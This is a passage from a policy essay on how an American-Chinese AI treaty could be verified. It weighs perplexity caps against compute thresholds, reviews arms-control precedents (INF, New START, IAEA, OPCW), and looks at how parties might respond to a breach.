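Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A week later, OpenAI's leaders took up the broader idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports that the leaders want safeguards in place before each step up in capability, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

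Perplexity has a clear advantage over a compute threshold when algorithms improve. If a company can then train an equally good model with a third of the operations, the run may fall below the threshold, but the model's perplexity stays the same. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own figures and an offer to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also warns that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still use reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, to make its models more capable.

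Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared models that anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose about half as fast as at the frontier of such models. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less, since companies under a cap would put more effort into the other stages of training.

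For two rival states, perplexity would also be much harder to verify than a chip count. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own figures, but Washington and Beijing would not accept each other's on trust. Inspectors would have to test the actual model on text it had never seen, without being able to copy the model and without the host seeing the text in advance. This would require the mutually verified data centre or one of its substitutes. Inspectors would also need to know that they were testing the host's best model. Commitments made during training could show that a given model came from a given run, but a better one might exist at an undeclared site.

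The two governments would also have to agree on the units for measuring how well a model predicts text. Models break text into pieces that may be longer or shorter than a word, and each developer does this differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 500. If one breaks the passage into 200 pieces, its loss per piece is 2.5 and its perplexity is about 12. If the other breaks it into 250, its loss per piece is 2 and its perplexity is about 7. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but a Chinese character carries more meaning than an English letter, so the governments would also have to agree on the test texts.

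A treaty could use both kinds of limit. The compute threshold would determine which training runs a state has to declare, and the resulting models would be tested for capabilities before anyone deployed them. Baker and colleagues give a similar example, in which developers have to test new frontier models for their potential to help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Countries could start declaring and counting chips with today's methods, and add the tests once they had a testing site that both sides trusted.

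## Whose findings stand, and what happens when parties fall out

Instruments can narrow a disagreement, but people still have to interpret the readings. Suppose American inspectors conclude that a data centre in Guizhou has trained an undeclared model, and China replies that the inspectors misread their equipment. If the two countries only inspect each other, nobody else has the standing to say who is right. A central inspectorate would have that standing, and supporters expect its findings to convince other governments and help the treaty survive the dispute.

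Past disputes support this only partly. In a few, nobody noticed the violation until it was far advanced. In most, governments knew or strongly suspected what was happening but couldn't agree on a response. Neutral inspectors can find evidence and persuade doubters, but they can't make a government act.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

Russia probably began developing the 9M729, a truck-launched cruise missile, by the mid-2000s. The INF Treaty banned the missile if it could fly more than 500 kilometres, but it let countries test missiles meant for ships or aircraft over longer distances from a fixed launcher on land. The US director of national intelligence said Russia had used this exception to disguise the missile's development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Russia first flew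 the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired it over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test looked legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

American intelligence noticed suspicious activity by 2008, and the Obama administration first raised it with Moscow in 2013. Russia denied any violation and did not acknowledge that the 9M729 existed until Washington published the missile's name in late 2017. It then said the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at its maximum range. Russia also complained about American target missiles and armed drones, and about launchers at a missile defence site in Romania.

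The treaty's joint commission took up the dispute in November 2016, at its first meeting in 13 years (Reif 2016, *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*), but made no progress. The commission met only once more, in December 2017.

In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 missile if the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile. Russia then showed foreign officers a launcher and a canister. According to Topychkanov and Davis, in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, the United States and most of its NATO allies stayed away, and it is unclear whether the canister contained a 9M729. The United States pointed out that displaying a missile doesn't show how far it can fly, and left the treaty on 2 August.

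A neutral panel could probably have answered the technical question. Brookings' *Russia denies it violates the INF Treaty* proposed that the commission arrange for American experts to examine a 9M729. Independent engineers could have estimated the missile's range by measuring its fuel tank and engine. They would have needed a real missile from Russia and, ideally, American data on the test flights, but sharing that data might have revealed how the United States collected it.

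It is much less clear that an independent finding would have saved the treaty. Russia had already deployed several battalions of the missile, and Washington also objected that China was free to build the weapons the treaty banned. The United States got the support it most needed without a neutral body, when its NATO allies publicly backed the accusation in December 2018. An independent finding would have mattered more to governments outside the alliance.

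The Americans did detect the violation, though slowly. Baker notes that five years after the first accusation, Russia reportedly had fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet Union's medium-range arsenal before the treaty, and tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate. That is fair for missiles, which take years to develop and deploy, but in an AI treaty, a five-year gap between the first suspicion and the first complaint would span several generations of models.

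### New START without inspectors

In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections because of the pandemic. In August 2022 the United States asked to resume them. Russia then exempted all its sites from inspection under a clause that allowed temporary exemptions, arguing that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out. The United States replied that the clause covered specific problems at specific sites, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). It also said that Russian inspectors had the visas and air routes they needed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

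An outside body could have settled some of this. Anyone with access to the paperwork could check whether Russian inspectors had visas and a legal route to the United States. Technical experts could also have assessed Russia's older complaint that it couldn't confirm that the United States had permanently converted 56 submarine launchers and 41 bombers to non-nuclear use.

But in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation and set conditions for resuming it that inspections could not satisfy. The United States would have to stop supporting Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Russia's lawyers argued that the United States was in material breach and that circumstances had fundamentally changed. The Americans called the suspension legally invalid, and no court ruled on either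 claim. The United States responded that year with countermeasures, withholding data and closing its own sites to Russian inspectors.

New START's limits on weapons outlasted its inspections by almost six years. Both governments said they would keep to the limits until the treaty expired, according to CISAC's *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*. In a report quoted by Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*, the State Department found no significant Russian activity above the limits by July 2023, but warned that its confidence would diminish. The two countries gradually lost the means of detecting cheating, though neither is known to have secretly exceeded the limits.

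New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the single extension its text allowed. Putin had proposed keeping the limits informally for another year. President Trump at first called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Hours after the expiry, Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and asked for a better one (DW, 2026). Russia's foreign minister said his country would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. By late September, talks on a successor had not begun, and the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

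Baker points out that the IAEA continued its inspections during the pandemic, while the United States and Russia suspended theirs. An agency's staff can keep working through a crisis under rights they already have. Two governments that agree to pause inspections must agree again to resume them, and by 2022 the United States and Russia were on opposite sides of a war.

### What the agencies found and missed

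The IAEA's clearest failure to detect a violation was in Iraq. Before 1991, Iraq ran part of its secret nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited regularly. The safeguards' designers had assumed that national intelligence agencies would find secret plants, but those agencies also missed the programme's true extent. It came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. The IAEA then concluded that it had always had the right to take environmental samples and to demand plant designs earlier, but had not used that right.

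In North Korea the inspectors detected cheating. Samples from their first visits in 1992 showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite images suggested where it had hidden the waste, and the IAEA asked to see two sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board reported the case to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze plutonium production for eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea built a bomb and tested it in 2006. Most governments had believed the inspectors but couldn't agree on what to do about a country that could shell Seoul and that China didn't want to see collapse.

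A powerful state may also disbelieve inspectors who are right. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The agency's report helped other governments resist American pressure to authorise the war, but the United States and Britain invaded anyway and found no such programme.

Both kinds of failure occurred with Iran. It built secret enrichment facilities that inspectors didn't find by themselves. Dissidents revealed them in 2002, possibly after American intelligence had tipped off the IAEA. The agency then investigated, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and extensive inspections. The United States left that deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year.

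On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in. Iran hasn't let inspectors into the bombed sites since. They last visited the country in September 2026, at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA can't account for 440.9 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to as much as 60%. By the agency's own measure of 25 kg of uranium-235 for a bomb, this is about

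440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 bombs' worth.

Inspectors would normally check such material every month. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had just declared. Its inspectors were due there on the day the attacks began.

At a Security Council meeting in October 2026, the head of the IAEA urged Iran to grant access immediately (Al-Monitor, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*). At an IAEA board meeting in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran answers that it can't discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and wants the agency to keep what it learns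 confidential. The earlier strikes damaged Iran's plants and ended the monitoring that would have shown what was left. A government deciding whether to declare its data centres will notice that declared sites were among the targets.

The OPCW's hardest case was Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. OPCW staff soon found gaps in the declaration, while Syrian forces went on using chlorine and sarin. A joint UN-OPCW team blamed the government for several attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017.

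OPCW members bypassed the veto by majority vote. In 2018 they let the organisation's own staff identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Stronger measures had to go through the Security Council, where Russia protected Syria, as Wasil (2024) recounts in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*. The OPCW's inspectors had known for years that Syria was hiding something, but the organisation learned that there might be more than 100 undeclared sites only after the Syrian government fell in December 2024.

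In a joint commission of two rivals, neither can outvote the other. The OPCW's members could at least put an official finding on record over the objections of Syria and Russia.

### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

Governments have accused each other of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention many times since 1997, but none has requested a challenge inspection. Governments seldom explain why they didn't request one, so the reasons are partly guesswork.

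The most obvious risk of accusing another state is being wrong. In 1993, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none, and China demanded an apology. A challenge inspection can also find nothing when the accusation is true, because the host has several days to move or destroy the evidence. The inspectors would then appear to have cleared a guilty state, and the accuser may have given away an intelligence source for nothing.

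The accused state can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser. The United States prepared for this in 1998 by passing a law that lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Other governments could reasonably wonder whether the United States would accept the kind of inspection it might demand of them.

Governments have usually had less confrontational options as well. After the Salisbury attack in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the nerve agent from samples taken in Britain. It got independent support for its account without asking to enter a Russian laboratory. In Syria, a fact-finding mission began work in 2014 with the government's consent. And the longer states go without issuing a challenge, the more hostile the first one will look.

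The right may have deterred some violations, but the record suggests that an AI treaty should not rely on formal accusations to find hidden data centres. The INF Treaty gave each side a quota of short-notice visits that needed no accusation. An AI treaty could extend this idea to undeclared sites by setting aside a few visits a year for them. Governments would then get used to such visits before a serious dispute arose.

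### Testing the claim of no major failures

In 2023, Baker compared the records of nuclear verification systems and found no known major failure in the strongest widely used system of each type. These were the INF Treaty, START and New START systems for missiles, IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol for civilian nuclear material, and the CTBTO's sensors for test bans. By this measure, the states that inspected each other under the missile treaties did as well as the international bodies.

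Baker acknowledges that such a comparison can't include undiscovered violations. Suppose a system has missed five serious violations. If each had a 50% chance of becoming known later, there is only about a 3% chance that all five would still be secret. If each had a 10% chance, there is a 59% chance that all five would still be secret and the system's record would look perfect. Baker thinks most successful nuclear weapons programmes become known, because states want the prestige and deterrence that come with a bomb, and new governments sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. A state would have less reason to reveal an illegal training run, because it could use the model for spying or research in secret.

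The systems have also faced few serious tests. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that pursued a weapons programme while applying the Additional Protocol, and of one allegation of serious secret cheating under the three missile treaties. A system that catches only half of all violations would still have about a one in eight chance of catching three in a row.

Looking only at the strongest systems also leaves out the failures that led to them. Iraq counts as a failure of the older safeguards but not of the Additional Protocol, which states created in response. The comparison measures only detection, so the INF Treaty counts as a success even though it collapsed. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, so the current uncertainty about its uranium would not count against the strongest system either. Baker's finding is good evidence that careful verification can work when states allow it,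 but it doesn't show how often they will.

### Do treaties with an agency last longer?

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Great Expiry" of verified agreements. It examines 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021, using another Uppsala database. Nearly 40% had no oversight of any kind. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The zero may depend on how the paper classifies treaties, since the 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires IAEA safeguards. The INF Treaty and New START have since ended.

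The finding suggests that rivals have become less willing to accept inspections of either kind. It doesn't show that treaties with an agency last longer, because the team's "independent" category includes those two treaties, even though their parties inspected each other. Wan, Tefera and colleagues think the most durable systems arose when adversaries had a great deal to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it.

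The IAEA and the OPCW have outlived the missile treaties, but this is partly because the treaties they verify have many members. A treaty between two countries ends when one of them leaves. When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, almost 190 states remained, and the IAEA went on inspecting most of them. That treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention also have no end date, whereas New START could last 15 years at most.

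An agency's ability to keep working after a member withdraws would matter less in an AI treaty. If the United States withdrew, an agency could still inspect everyone else, but the treaty would no longer cover most of the world's AI chips, and China would have little reason to stay. If a smaller country withdrew, the agency would be more useful, because its staff, sensors and records would continue to serve the remaining members.

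### An "IAEA for AI"

Wasil thinks the IAEA and the OPCW are good at establishing facts but depend on powerful states to act on them. Those states change their minds, as the United States did about the Iran deal. Wasil doesn't regard this as fatal to an AI agreement, because it would only have to last until a joint laboratory had learned how to build and control superintelligent systems safely, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years.

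Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, also likes the idea of an agency but warns that access and credibility would not be enough. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, Brundage writes, but bombs were falling on the country anyway. Brundage also sees a "last mile" problem that arises before anyone has to decide on a penalty. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched but could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about that. Similarly, an AI agency might know all about the ten largest data centres but still miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research.

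Such a change might take hours or even seconds. The Iran deal, by contrast, aimed to keep the country about a year from a bomb, which left time to negotiate. Brundage hopes that AI systems could eventually do some of the auditing fast enough to keep up, but nobody yet knows which risks this would work for.

Neither writer's worry is a reason to prefer reciprocal verification. Two rivals who inspect each other also have to decide what to do about a breach, and their inspectors can't see intentions either. Their intelligence services may learn more about intentions from intercepted messages and informants. But other governments can't check such evidence, and after the American claims about Iraq in 2003 they have good reason to be sceptical of it.

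### Responding to an AI breach

The table shows how long governments took to move from a strong sign of a violation to a formal finding or public accusation, and then to a collective penalty or a withdrawal.

| Dispute | First strong sign | Formal finding or public accusation | Collective penalty or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium | 1992 | April 1993 | UN sanctions in 2006, after a nuclear test |
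| Iran's secret enrichment | 2002 | September 2005 | UN sanctions in December 2006 |
| Russia's 9M729 | 2008 | July 2014 | US withdrawal in August 2019 |
| Syria's chemical attacks after it joined the convention | 2014 | August 2016 | Loss of OPCW voting rights in April 2021 |

The fastest finding, on North Korea, took most of a year. In nine or ten months, a developer with 100,000 H100s could complete about ten training runs of 10²⁶ operations. The parties to an AI treaty would therefore need to agree on responses beforehand.

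Suppose the United States and China have promised to declare all runs above that size. American inspectors find strong signs of an undeclared run at a Chinese site, and China refuses to let them return.

Under reciprocal verification, the United States could close its own data centres to Chinese inspectors the same day. But both sides would then know less, and New START shows that such a step can easily become permanent. The United States could instead keep the inspections going and suspend its own duty to declare large runs or, if the treaty capped training, its own cap. This would stop China from gaining an advantage by cheating. But if the treaty was meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model, a second unrestrained developer would make things worse.

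Trade measures would put more pressure on the violator without starting a race. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual one. They present the threat as a way to reach an agreement, but a government could use similar pressure to punish a breach, for example by stopping sales of chips or chipmaking equipment.

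The threat works only if the other side still has something to lose. The United States already restricts many chip sales to China, so it would have to relax some of these restrictions under the treaty before it could threaten to restore them. The threat will weaken as China's own chip industry grows. China could also retaliate, for instance by withholding rare earths that Western manufacturers need. That might be China's strongest response if the United States were the violator.

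A neutral finding would probably help most with trade measures. The United States can withdraw from a treaty on its own, but it can't cut off the supply of advanced chips without help from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Their companies would lose business, and their governments would want convincing evidence first. A neutral agency's report might persuade them within days, while American intelligence briefings could take months.

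A central inspectorate would normally send the case to its governing council and perhaps then to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto sanctions against themselves and probably against a close ally. MIRI's two-member council would have the same problem. A council that decided by majority could at least record a violation, as the OPCW did with Syria, but neither country has shown any interest in joining one that could outvote it.

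The 2015 Iran deal prevented permanent members of the UN Security Council from using their vetoes to shield Iran from renewed sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

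An American-Chinese treaty could use the same mechanism with a shorter deadline, since a run with 100,000 H100s takes only 29 days. Chip shipments would stop automatically unless both governments agreed within, say, five days that the host had resolved the complaint. The weak point is the trigger, because a government that could start the countdown alone could punish its rival with a false accusation, but if both had to agree, the accused would refuse. The decision could instead go to a small technical panel, which would determine only whether the evidence met a standard set out in the treaty, such as a broken seal or a chip count more than 10% above the declared number. Washington and Beijing might accept such a panel more readily than an agency with the power to judge them, because they would have written the penalty.
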